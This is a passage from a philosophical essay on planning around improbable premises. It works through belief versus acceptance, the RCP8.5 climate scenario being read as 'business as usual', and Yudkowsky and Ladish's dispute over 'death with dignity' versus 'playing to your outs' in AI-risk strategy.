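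Ross and Schroeder think 1/2 is much too low a threshold for belief. In their example, Flip knows that an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads. On Weatherson's account, he has to believe that the next American penny tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads, though surely he could simply have no opinion about it. Ross and Schroeder also object that people would gain and lose beliefs as the stakes changed. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. On an account like Weatherson's, she would stop believing it as soon as someone offered her that bet.

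Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, has since called it a mistake to work out what people believe from the results of their deliberation. He now looks at what they put into it, and describes belief as taking something to be settled, except in special cases such as those with high stakes. The planner can choose X either by multiplying by 0.15 or by starting from the early date, but she puts the early date itself into her reasoning only when she takes it as given.

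### A habit of treating the premise as true

Ross and Schroeder build their own account of belief on this difference. Renzo has to return a DVD within twenty minutes or pay a $5 fine. The express costs $3 and will get him to the store on time. Another train costs $2 but is as likely as not to miss his stop. He works out that he would pay $3 if he took the express and $4.50 on average if he took the other train, so he takes the express. He has ignored a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to pay the fare twice. Had he included it, the figures would have been $3.0003 and $4.5002. By ignoring the chance, he treats it as true that his ticket will work, whereas including it would mean treating this only as extremely probable. He would take the express either way, so his choice can't show which way he reasoned.

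On Ross and Schroeder's account, believing something involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true in one's reasoning. This tendency is overridden when being wrong would obviously be harmful. In their example, Sarah's friend has told her that the sandwich on the right is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. She gives the right-hand one to a guest without hesitation, but when her nephew visits, she gives him tuna because he has a severe peanut allergy. Ross and Schroeder think she can still believe what her friend said, even though she doesn't rely on it while she has the allergy in mind.

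When the planner first adopts her premise, she has to apply it deliberately. A year later, a student asks her about a five-year doctorate, and she advises against it without deciding to rely on the premise, because the possibility of a later date never occurs to her. If the same thing happens when she thinks about her pension, she has the kind of tendency that Ross and Schroeder associate with belief, even if her credence has not changed.

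Weatherson's 2005 account rules this out because it builds belief out of credences and preferences. Ross and Schroeder argue that belief can't be built this way. Someone could have all the right credences and preferences and still always reason with probabilities, as Renzo does when he includes the scanner. They conclude that belief is a separate state. Jackson defends a similar dualism with the example of jealous Jim, and Schroeder argues elsewhere that dualism best explains how stakes could affect belief without affecting credence. If the dualists are right, the planner needs more than a regular check on her credence, because it could stay at 15% while she gradually comes to believe the scenario.

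A habit of using a premise isn't necessarily a belief. Ross and Schroeder say that belief involves this tendency, but not that everything with the tendency is a belief. A chess player who has trained herself to assume that her opponent will find the best reply may do so automatically, even against a beginner she expects to blunder. She doesn't believe the beginner will find that reply and would bet against it. So the planner should check whether her habit stays in the setting where she formed it. If she reasons automatically from the early date in hiring meetings, that could be practised acceptance, but it is harder to explain that way if she also does it when choosing a mortgage.

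The sandwich example also shows that a quarterly review is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose that every three months the planner sets her premise aside, puts 15% into the leverage test and makes an honest decision. A believer could do the same, because the tendency to treat a premise as true gives way when she considers what happens if she is wrong. Sarah handles her nephew's lunch correctly and still believes what her friend told her. What the planner assumes between reviews, when she isn't thinking about being wrong, is better evidence of whether she believes her premise.

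Would it be rational for her to believe in the early date? For Ross and Schroeder, a belief is worth having if it saves effort without leading to too many bad conclusions. They argue that good rules for forming beliefs would exclude improbable propositions, because rules that let them in would either admit many harmful ones or take a lot of work to screen those out. They allow that an occasional improbable proposition might do no harm. The planner could claim that hers is one of these exceptions, since she has already screened it with the leverage test. But she ran that test only on the choice between X and Y. If she believed in the early date, she would also rely on it in decisions she never tested, and it would lead her to get some of them wrong, such as her pension.

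### Reasoning from the chance instead

Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, would object to the planner's relying on her premise even if she never came to believe it. They hold that a person should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Suppose a doctor considers an operation that could well kill the patient but is worth the risk. If he operates on the grounds that the patient will survive, he does the right thing for a bad reason. So does someone who is offered $5 for a lottery ticket worth $2 on average and sells it on the grounds that it will lose.

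Hawthorne and Stanley point out that Fantl and McGrath's principle doesn't explain what is wrong here. The doctor should operate whether or not he assumes the patient will live, so he passes the test of acting as if the patient will live. The planner is in the same position when X would do ten times as much good as Y. She is right to choose X, but "AI systems will do all AI research within two years" is a bad reason for choosing it, because she doesn't know it.

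They think she should reason from the chance. If you come to a fork in the road and have good evidence that the restaurant is on the left, you may turn left, but your reason should be that the restaurant is probably there, since that is what you know. Which reason you use can change what you do. A person who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on her walk, while a person who thinks it will rain stays at home. Similarly, a planner who reasons from "there is a 15% chance" will work on X and keep paying into her pension, while one who reasons from the early date will work on X and stop paying into it.

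She may not know that the chance is 15%. Hawthorne and Stanley mean the probability supported by everything she knows, and they accept that people don't always know what that is. But she doesn't need an exact figure. If X does 10 times as much good as Y, X is the better choice whenever the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%, so she only needs to know that it is above that. If she knows only that the chance is between 5% and 40%, X has to do more than 19 times as much good as Y before she knows enough to choose it. She can also reason directly from the facts that support the chance, as a driver might turn left because three of the five people she asked pointed that way.

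The norm is demanding, and not everyone accepts it. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* argues that people can properly act on things they don't know. If Hawthorne and Stanley are right, Bratman's builder shouldn't take it for granted that every subcontractor will charge the top of the range. He should reason that the bill *might* reach $150,000, which is how Paglieri describes his reasoning. The planner would likewise have to factor the 15% into every decision, and her staff would lose the fixed date that lets them work together.

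She may be able to keep the fixed date and still respect the norm. She doesn't know that the early date is real, but she and her staff do know that their plan assumes it. When the recruiter turns down a five-year training scheme, his reason can be that the plan allows two years, which he knows to be true. Her own reason for having the plan can be the chance that the early date is real and the leverage she would have if it is. This changes only a few words, but "the plan allows two years" is harder to mistake for a forecast than "we have two years". It also invites a new colleague to ask why the plan allows only two.

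### Believing for the good it would do

Pragmatic encroachment is about the consequences of acting on a false belief. Holding a belief can also have effects of its own. Soter mentions a sick person who may be more likely to recover if she believes she will, regardless of the evidence, and cites the philosopher Susanna Rinard for such cases. Rinard thinks practical benefits like this can be reasons to believe.

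Most philosophers disagree, and Fantl and McGrath's encroachment doesn't commit them to this view. They imagine that someone threatens you with great pain if you go on believing that George W. Bush is president, as he was when they wrote. They say you ought to try to get rid of the belief, but you are still justified in holding it. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) take a position in between in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, keeping the idea that practical factors can shift a kind of threshold for belief. Permissivists think that the same evidence can make more than one attitude reasonable, so practical considerations might settle which to take. This seems unlikely to help the planner, since evidence that supports a credence of 15% hardly permits her to believe outright.

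Suppose Rinard is right all the same. The planner's leverage is a reason to get work X done, and accepting the early date already achieves that. To have a practical reason for believing it, she needs some benefit that acceptance doesn't provide. The most plausible one is relief from the strain of relying on something she doubts. If this made her 10% better at X, X would do 11 units of good at the early date instead of 10. At a credence of 15%, the improvement is worth 0.15 units in expectation.

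She has to weigh this gain against the decisions that belief would get wrong. Suppose she must choose between a project that would do 3 units of good at the early date and one that would do 1 unit at the later date. With a 15% chance of the early date, the later-date project is worth 0.40 units more in expectation, but if she believed in the early date, she would choose the other one. That mistake would lose more than twice what her extra energy adds. If she only accepted the early date, she could set it aside for an afternoon and choose correctly. Believing would be better only if nearly all her decisions came out the same at 15% as at certainty, or if it made her much more than 10% better at her work.

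## RCP8.5, a climate scenario read as a forecast

Since 2011, climate researchers have worked with RCP8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions keep rising for most of the century and nobody adopts policies to stop them. The debaters held their premises for a few days at most and the planner is an invented person, but these researchers have left a public record of what they said about their premise. The people who built RCP8.5 described it as a high-end case, but many who used it called it "business as usual".

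### A scenario with a strong signal

To project future warming, climate modellers need figures for future emissions, which depend on population, wealth, technology and politics. Energy modellers supply these figures as scenarios. For the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), they prepared four, called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trap.

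*The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) explains how the modellers chose the four pathways. They wanted to cover the whole range of published scenarios. They kept the pathways about 2 watts per square metre apart so that the climate results would be distinguishable, and chose an even number so that there would be no obvious middle one. Each pathway had to be plausible, but not necessarily likely.

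RCP8.5 is the highest of the Representative Concentration Pathways. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest improvements in technology and no climate policy. According to Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, emissions this high require burning about 6.5 times as much coal in 2100 as when he was writing. The scenario's forcing was near the 90th percentile of published no-policy scenarios, though about 40 others had similarly high forcing.

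*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that that percentile doesn't mean a 10% chance, because the people who wrote the scenarios never designed them to be equally likely. If one team publishes thirty versions of a coal-heavy future and another publishes a single solar-heavy one, the count reflects how the teams work and is weak evidence of how likely each future is.

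Hausfather explains that an extreme scenario is useful because more warming makes its effects easier to distinguish from random variation in the weather. If the effect on, say, storm rainfall is half as large, a modeller needs about four times as many simulations to detect it with the same confidence, and each one takes an enormous amount of computing. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, adds that strong forcing is a better test of the models.

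For these purposes it doesn't matter how likely RCP8.5 is. An engineer who loads a steel beam until it breaks learns how it fails without predicting that anyone will load it so heavily. Used this way, RCP8.5 is a purer practical premise than the planner's, because the planner has to multiply her leverage by a probability before she knows whether her premise is worth using. But other people use the same simulations to decide how high to build a sea wall or which crops to breed, and for them the probability matters a great deal.

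### How it became "business as usual"

Riahi and colleagues, who developed RCP8.5, called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that it was at the high end of the many published business-as-usual scenarios. Readers dropped "high-emission" and kept the rest of the label. Riahi later told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

Researchers also had little else to use. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without any climate policy, so anyone comparing futures with and without such policy would naturally pick it for the latter. Richard Moss and colleagues, who laid out the plan for the RCPs in 2010, had warned against this comparison because the pathways also differ in their assumptions about society and technology. Fuller scenarios, including several no-policy futures, were due in time for the 2013 report but came out in 2017.

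According to Hausfather, hundreds of papers called RCP8.5 the business-as-usual outcome. For example, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper about coral reefs, lists RCP8.5 as a "business-as-usual" scenario that assumes no future efforts to cut emissions. The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment claimed that emissions were tracking RCP8.5. Glen Peters, research director at the climate institute CICERO in Norway, told Hausfather that almost no modellers still understood why the pathways had been developed.

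A small change in how someone reads the label can greatly change their credence in the scenario. Suppose a biologist in 2014 thinks there is a 40% chance that the world adopts no further climate policy, and a 10% chance that emissions would then be as high as in RCP8.5. Her credence in RCP8.5 is 4%, ignoring the tiny chance of such emissions in a world with more policy. She then reads in paper after paper that RCP8.5 *is* what happens without policy, and she raises the 10% to 80%, although nobody has learned anything new about coal. Her credence in RCP8.5 is now 32%.

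Reading RCP8.5 as a forecast also distorts estimates of progress. A post on the website Skeptical Science puts the average no-policy scenario at about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. Policy and cheaper technology have cut expected warming by about 0.7 °C from that level, but the cut seems to be about 1.7 °C when measured from RCP8.5.

### The argument over cumulative emissions

Hausfather and Peters criticized the label "business as usual" for RCP8.5 in *Nature* in January 2020. They argued that using it for an unlikely future could make people defeatist and lead them to overestimate the cost of climate action. They also thought that modellers who publish scenarios without saying how likely they are leave readers to guess.

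Some climate scientists thought this missed the point. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that the usual range for business as usual was 3 to 5 °C, and that a newspaper column had already used Hausfather's case to play down the need for rapid emissions cuts. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the phrase but didn't think the change was very substantive.

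Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy published a defence of RCP8.5 in August 2020. The two sides disagreed about figures as well as words:

| | Hausfather and Peters | Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2020 | Being "on track" this early means little | RCP8.5 is within 1% of actual cumulative CO2 emissions |
| 2030 | Current policies are closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 | RCP8.5 is the closest of the four |
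| 2050 | Closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 | Midway between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, before counting feedbacks such as thawing permafrost |
| 2100 | About 3 °C under current policies, against about 5 °C in RCP8.5 | Emissions as high as RCP8.5's are still highly plausible |

The 1% match is weaker evidence than it sounds. As Peters told Hausfather, every scenario looks on track at first because modellers start them all from the same year. If emissions stay flat in one scenario and grow by 1% a year in another, their cumulative totals are only about 8% apart after 15 years, but after 95 years the second emits about 2.6 times as much each year as the first. With gaps this small early on, the result can depend on the least certain part of the total, emissions from land use, and the two sides disagreed about those. Hausfather and Peters said the defence relied on shaky estimates of land-use emissions and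 assumed that they would rise, whereas the RCPs have them falling. Schwalm and his co-authors replied that projections have repeatedly shown a peak in land-use emissions that hasn't come.

The two sides also cited very different probabilities. Schwalm and his co-authors pointed to an economic study, co-written by William Nordhaus, which found a 35% chance that emissions will exceed RCP8.5's by 2100. Hausfather cited a survey of energy experts who gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among no-policy futures, and allowing for policy would lower that further. At 35%, designing for RCP8.5 makes sense if its benefit when the scenario occurs is more than about 1.9 times the benefit of the alternative when it doesn't. At 5%, the benefit would have to be more than 19 times as large.

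The defenders had a better argument for decisions that run to 2050. The choice of scenario matters less for these, because the projected climates don't diverge much until around then. A port authority planning a quay to last until 2045 can use RCP8.5 at little extra cost and err on the safe side, as the builder does. This argument wouldn't apply to a sea wall meant to last until 2100.

They also insisted that scenarios are planning tools and not predictions. But to show that RCP8.5 was useful, they argued that it fitted past emissions and was plausible for 2100, which are reasons to think it likely. The paper's press release, Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, quotes their conclusion that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it." They may have been right about the next few decades. But a planner whose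 funder asks why she plans on a two-year timeline would be similarly tempted to cite evidence that the date is near, even though she chose it for its leverage.

### What the modellers did next

Every few years, climate modelling groups around the world run the same set of scenarios to compare results. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios for the current round. They say emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Van Vuuren also led the 2011 overview of the RCPs.

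A scenario called High takes its place. In it, countries weaken or abandon their climate policies and emissions are as high as the team judges plausible, though still below SSP5-8.5. The team says that High is not a business-as-usual scenario and warns that Medium, which keeps policies as they stood in 2025, is not a "most likely" one. Across the whole set, warming in 2100 ranges from around 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C. Warming under High could still exceed 4 °C if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a note from the scenario modellers' association.

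The team declined to give probabilities, arguing that any method for producing them rests on judgments that researchers don't widely share. It defines a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood is not negligible, and expects the scenarios at either end to be less likely than those in between. Experts can disagree about whether a scenario meets that definition. AEI (2025) quotes a review comment by Jean-François Lamarque, a co-author of the 2011 overview, who found the upward bend of emissions in the High scenario hard to justify and asked whether the team had ignored the critics of RCP8.5.

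The new scenarios were less than six months old when a *New York Times* opinion piece told readers that "a new round of forecasts" was alarming. *Fool Us Once* (Pielke 2026), a post by a long-standing critic of how researchers use RCP8.5, cites the piece, which Hausfather co-wrote with one other author. Newspaper readers had only the word "forecasts" to judge by, though it is weak evidence of what Hausfather believes, given everything he has written on the subject.

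### Did the specialists come to believe it?

The people who built RCP8.5 show little sign of drift. In 2011 they wrote down where it stood among other scenarios, and van Vuuren's account to Hausfather eight years later agrees. He said that they never meant it as business as usual, and that it had become less likely since they made it because of new climate policies and unexpectedly cheap solar and wind power. The 2011 papers record their original view, as a written price for the $1 ticket would record the planner's.

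Other specialists had some grounds for taking high emissions seriously. According to Skeptical Science, many people in the late 2000s thought the world was heading for around 4 °C of warming by 2100 under the policies of the time. A researcher who gave RCP8.5 a fairly high credence in 2011 may have been following the evidence. If she made a mistake, it was failing to lower that credence as the evidence changed.

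The IPCC assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, but surveys have asked IPCC authors how much warming they expect. Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 211 of them for *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* and found that most doubted the world would keep warming well below 2 °C. The same year, *The Guardian* approached 843 senior IPCC authors and editors, and 380 replied (Table.Media, *Survey*, 2024). Of these, 77% expected at least 2.5 °C by 2100 and nearly half expected 3 °C or more (Common Dreams, 2024). The median estimate was therefore between 2.5 and 3 °C, close to the warming projected under current policies and far below the 5 °C that Hausfather and Peters associate with RCP8.5.

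These experts were pessimistic, but most of them can't have been treating RCP8.5 as a forecast. Both surveys came four years after the *Nature* article, so they can't show what the same people would have said in 2014. More than half of those *The Guardian* contacted didn't reply, and the most pessimistic may have been the most likely to answer. Damon Matthews, one of Wynes's co-authors, told the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability that policy and social change will decide how fast emissions fall, and that climate scientists have no special expertise in those.

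The papers' wording is no better as evidence of what researchers believe. In the coral-reef paper, business as usual means the absence of further efforts to cut emissions, and a researcher can describe that future without expecting it. A marine biologist may also use the phrase because the papers she cites use it, or run RCP8.5 to compare her results with theirs. The National Climate Assessment's claim about tracking is stronger evidence, since it describes the actual world, but a committee can publish a sentence that few of its members have thought about. Two probabilities from each researcher, given some years apart like the builder's two guesses, would be better evidence.

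It seems most likely that the credence rose among people who had no part in choosing the scenario. The energy modellers knew why its emissions were so high. Most of the ecologists, officials and journalists who received it didn't, and they saw experts using it everywhere under a name that sounded like a prediction. Taking the name at face value was a reasonable response to misleading testimony, so credence could have risen without any reader selecting evidence as the planner did. But the field as a whole came to think RCP8.5 more likely than its makers did, without any new evidence about emissions.

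On a small planning team, the people who choose the premise also use it, so they are less likely to forget why they chose it. New staff and outside readers may not know the reason, just as they may not know why "AI 2027", a scenario of very fast AI progress, has that year in its title. A team of ten can also ask every member for a probability in an afternoon. But climate researchers had the advantage of three other pathways to run alongside RCP8.5, and of rivals who could make a career of criticising it. Even so, the critics took years to be heard. The earliest critique that van Vuuren and colleagues cite in 2026 dates from 2017, six years after RCP8.5 came out, and a team with a two-year planning horizon would have reached the end of it long before then.

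## The dispute over "playing to your outs" in AI safety

A dispute that began in AI safety in 2022 concerns hopeful premises, unlike the gloomy RCP8.5. It is over whether people who think the situation is nearly lost may plan on an unlikely assumption that would save it if true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long worked on making advanced AI safe. On 1 April 2022 he published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title was a joke for the date, but he was serious in saying that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. He suggested that people stop counting on survival and work to improve the odds slightly.

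One of the imagined readers in the post has a clever scheme for saving the world. There are strong arguments that it can't work, but if they are right, everyone dies anyway, so the reader asks whether he should act as if he believed in the scheme. This is an extreme example of the argument for accepting a premise because of its leverage. The reader thinks nothing he does will matter if the scheme fails, so H is zero and even the faintest chance of success is enough to justify acting on the premise.

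Yudkowsky says people should not plan on a high-leverage scenario. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agrees with much of his reasoning but wants people to think more like a card player who is losing and still trying to win.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

Yudkowsky's most basic complaint is that someone who conditions his picture of the world on a falsehood has "mentally stepped out of reality". A falsehood here is something untrue on the "mainline", the course of events that the person considers most likely. But the imagined reader asked whether he should *act* as if he believed in the scheme, and Yudkowsky's warning is about the reader's probability models. A person who only accepts the scheme changes his plans without changing his probabilities.

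Yudkowsky also disputes that everything worth doing depends on the scheme. If humanity survives, he expects it to be because people kept working in the bad situation they were actually in, something turned out better than their model predicted, and they had the resources and sanity to use it. He says such surprises happen, but the one that comes is unlikely to be the one a particular person was hoping for.

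Whether it is better to prepare for one lucky surprise or to do general work depends partly on how many surprises are possible. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20, each with a 0.5% chance, and at most one will happen. Someone who prepares for just one has a 0.5% chance of being useful. Someone who does general work that would be a tenth as useful, whichever surprise came, has a 10% chance of being a tenth as useful. That is worth 1% of a full success, twice as much as the specialist's work. With only five such surprises, the general work is worth 0.25% and the specialist does better. Yudkowsky evidently thinks there are many, but he gives no way to count them.

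Yudkowsky's most quoted argument is about repetition. Someone who assumes away one unpleasant fact will meet another, and will assume that away too because otherwise they are doomed. Each assumption makes the world they are planning for less probable. Yudkowsky says that if there were a good expected-utility argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make "exactly one of them, ever". He adds that most people who reason this way don't notice when they do it, let alone keep count.

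Yudkowsky also questions the estimate of success itself. He thinks plans for aligning an advanced AI with human interests go wrong in ways nobody foresees. If a plan looks certain to work, even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance. If it looks 40% likely to work, he would give it no chance. He offers these figures as rough impressions, but they imply a large adjustment. The leverage ratio needed is 1.5 if the chance of success is 40%, and 99 if the real chance is 1%.

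Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), restated the premise behind this adjustment four years later. He thinks plans are especially prone to fail when the task is new, nobody can reach the system to repair it, and a failure leaves no second try. NASA's engineers expected the Viking 1 Mars lander to need repairs, so they built it to receive software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because propellant vapours had leaked and built up during an 11-month flight that no test on Earth had reproduced.

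Yudkowsky picked these cases because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such projects fail. Viking 1 had also worked on Mars for six years before the bad update. The cases show competent people overlooking the fault that mattered, which is a good reason to lower a first estimate, but they don't show by how much.

Finally, he thinks such schemes usually do harm. They tend to come from people who dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and they draw effort away from work that would help in more likely scenarios. Suppose a scheme raises humanity's chance of survival by 2 percentage points if an assumption with 10% credence holds, and lowers it by half a point if it doesn't, perhaps by making governments distrust the field. The expected gain is 0.2 points and the expected loss is 0.45. The reader left out this loss when he assumed that nothing else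 mattered.

### How many premises may a planner accept?

Suppose a planner accepts several premises. She gives each a credence of 0.3, they are independent, and her work is useful only if all of them hold. Some rival work is useful whenever at least one fails. The (1 − c)/c test gives these thresholds:

| Premises accepted | Joint credence | Leverage ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
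| 2 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 122 |

Acceptance is closed under deduction, so a planner who accepts each of the four premises also accepts that all four are true, even though she would bet against that at 122 to 1.

Yudkowsky is right that planning on more improbable premises quickly becomes harder to justify, but his limit of "exactly one" doesn't follow. The difficulty depends on the product of the premises' credences, and the number of premises is a poor guide to that product. Ten independent premises at 0.99 have a joint credence of about 0.90, and people routinely plan on dozens of things that likely. A single premise at 0.005 needs a ratio of 199, while four independent premises at 0.3 need only about 122.

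There is a better argument for a small number of premises. Suppose the planner's work would raise the chance of survival by 5 percentage points if her first premise is true. Adding a second premise with probability 0.3 makes sense only if her work would then raise the chance by more than 5/0.3, or 16.7, points in the narrower scenario. A third premise, also at 0.3, would require more than 55.6 points, and a fourth more than 185. A probability can't rise by more than 100 points, so she can adopt at most three premises. The limit depends on her figures. If her work would already add 40 points under the first premise, a second would require more than 133, so she can adopt only one.

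A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can do this "approximately once" before it becomes a bad idea. The commenter found that plausible but was a little confused about why. "Approximately once" is a fair rule of thumb for premises with a probability of around 0.3, in a field where people overrate their leverage.

The imagined reader could reply that the table doesn't apply to him. If every world in which his premises fail is lost whatever anyone does, the rival work is worth nothing and he can add as many premises as he likes. This reply is valid, so the counting argument depends on Yudkowsky's other claim, that ordinary work on the likely course of events still has some value because of surprises nobody can name in advance. If H is above zero, however small, some number of premises is too many.

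The reply also becomes harder to make honestly the second time. When the reader adopts his first premise, he may sincerely think that everything is lost without it. When he meets the next unpleasant fact, he sees that his scheme will fail unless he assumes that one away too. He mistakes this for losing everything, but he may still be able to do some good in the worlds he set aside, where the first premise is false.

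Drift makes this worse, because if he has come to believe the first premise, he will test the second at a credence of 0.3 instead of 0.09. Work that does five times as much good as its rival will then pass, because he is using a threshold of 2.3 when it should be 10.

All of these figures assume that the premises are independent, and premises about AI rarely are. For example, *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on estimating the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival, distinguishes methods of overseeing AI that use AI themselves from methods that don't. The chance that the first kind works is 1 if the overseeing AI is aligned and 0 if it isn't.

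Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding, and AI-based oversight will work if and only if alignment succeeds. A planner who accepts that both will work has a 50% credence in the two together, so adding the second premise doesn't lower her credence. If the two were independent, it would be 25%. Someone who counts them as separate chances of survival will overestimate the chance that at least one works, putting it at 75% instead of 50%.

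Accepting several premises that support each other therefore requires a lower ratio than the table suggests. If each premise after the first has a 0.8 chance of holding given the earlier ones, four premises have a joint credence of 0.154 and need a ratio of only 5.5. Premises can also make each other less likely. A planner might hope both that alignment turns out to be easy and that a frightening accident persuades governments to halt AI development, but such an accident is less likely if alignment is easy. With a chance of 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second given the first, the pair needs a ratio of about 32. She has to keep a list of the premises she has already accepted and estimate how likely each new one is *given those*.

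### Ladish's card player

Ladish took the phrase "playing to your outs" from the card game Magic: The Gathering, after a friend, Eli Rose, brought it up. An out is a card that would still let a losing player win. When she is far enough behind, playing safe only delays the loss, so she works out which cards could save her and plays to win if she draws one.

Suppose she has 30 cards left in her deck, three of which deal three damage to an opponent. Her opponent has eight life points and will beat her next turn unless she holds her creatures back to defend, which would give her one more turn. If she defends, the opponent stays at eight and no card she can draw will win the game. If she attacks with everything, the opponent drops to three, and she wins if her next card is one of the three damage cards. She should attack, for a 10% chance of winning. She plays as though that card were coming,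 but she would bet against it at even money. Bratman's builder treats his budget the same way.

Ladish thinks "playing to your outs" is the strategy Yudkowsky recommends under a more motivating name. To him, "dying with dignity" sounds like a terminally ill patient accepting the end, while a good card player who knows she will probably lose keeps looking for ways to win. He rejects planning as if one unlikely scheme will work. Because people don't know in advance what their outs are, he expects them to spend much of their time searching for some, such as alignment methods that might work, exceptional researchers, or policies that would slow the race between AI developers.

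He also distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks a person may work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

This distinction is better than he makes it sound. If a step is necessary for survival, no work can save anyone in the worlds where it fails, so a planner who assumes it succeeds loses nothing, like Bratman's soldier planning his tour. She can also assume that the other necessary steps succeed, without having to meet the thresholds in the table. With four independent necessary steps at 0.3 each, the chance of survival is 0.81%, and raising one step to 0.4 increases it to 1.08%. That gain is small, but she has no better one available unless another step is easier to improve.

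The case for working on the step then depends on whether the step is necessary. Yudkowsky's imagined reader thinks his scheme is, since he says that everyone dies if it fails. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of succeeding, and the planner's work on it would add 2 percentage points to the chance of survival if it succeeds. Other work would add half a point if the step fails but there is another route to survival. If she is 95% sure that there is no other route, the other work adds 0.025 points on average when the step fails. The ratio of the two gains is then 80, far above the 9 she needs at 10%. If she is only 50% sure, the other work adds 0.25 points on average and the ratio is 8, just below what she needs. She therefore needs a separate credence that the step is necessary, and a person who is attached to a scheme is badly placed to judge this.

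### Measuring progress in log odds

Ladish also adopts, for the sake of argument, Yudkowsky's aim of maximising the log odds of survival. Doubling the odds from 1 to 999 to 2 to 999 adds one "bit". This raises the chance of survival only from 0.1% to about 0.2%, but Yudkowsky thinks a bit is easier to care about than a tenth of a percentage point. One commenter on Ladish's post thought that playing to outs might fit the standard axioms of rational choice, unlike the log-odds approach.

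The difference shows up when a planner is unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is very hard, with survival at 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is moderate, with survival at 50%. One project would add one bit of log-odds only if the problem is very hard, and another would add one bit only if it is moderate. If she averages the bits, the first project scores 0.9 and the second 0.1. But one bit raises the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points in the very hard case and 16.7 points in the moderate case, so the first project raises her overall chance of survival by 0.09 points and the second by 1.67.

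Yudkowsky speaks of the log odds of humanity's survival, which suggests that she should work out a single overall probability before converting it into odds. If she does, the second project comes out far ahead. She would then be planning for the hopeful scenario based on her own probabilities, without believing that it is true. Yudkowsky has reasoned similarly about his own effort, writing that he worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely because effort counted for most then. But 50% was his estimate at the time rather than a premise he had adopted.

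### Outs that nobody can see

The main objection to Ladish came from a commenter called Joe_Collman, who argued that people trying to prevent an AI disaster don't know their outs the way a Magic player does. They may mistake something else for an out, and the outs they know of may be a small share of all that exist. While playing to those few, they may ruin others without noticing.

In the card example, the player can attack with everything because she knows that defending is worthless. Suppose instead that a planner knows one out, which gives a 2% chance of survival if she commits everything to it, and that outs she hasn't thought of are worth 6% in total. If committing everything would ruin half of those, perhaps by using up public trust that they depend on, the chance of survival falls from 6% to 5%. Her estimate of the known out was accurate, but she still did harm because she set H to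 zero when she only meant that she couldn't see anything there.

Another commenter pointed out that one of the outs in a complicated game is that the next few turns go better than expected, and that generally sound moves are usually the best way to use that luck. A third compared safety work to software with bugs nobody has located, where it makes sense to tidy up the code. On this view "dignity" is a practical measure, because when two plans both seem to have zero chance of preventing extinction, people can judge which is saner more reliably than which is likelier to succeed.

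Ladish accepted that finding outs is hard but thought Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty. Ladish expected that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people worked out how to win and then did it. He said he knew of no outs himself and was working on things that outs might require, which is much closer to preparatory work than to an all-out gamble. He also worried that constant talk of failure stops people from looking for good plans, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from it.

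The commenters raised two further problems with the card game analogy. A card player's only aim is to win, so any win is better than any loss. But a drastic action that improves humanity's chances by 2% may be worth a great deal of suffering, while one that improves them by 0.02% may not, even if no better out exists. A card player also makes all her own moves, whereas a hundred people who each play to a different out may work against each other, especially if each one's plan does damage in the worlds where the others' premises hold.

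Joe_Collman also thought it far easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few readers who concluded that desperate measures were necessary could do more harm than many others did good. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The example is only partly reassuring, because that attack killed more than a dozen people.

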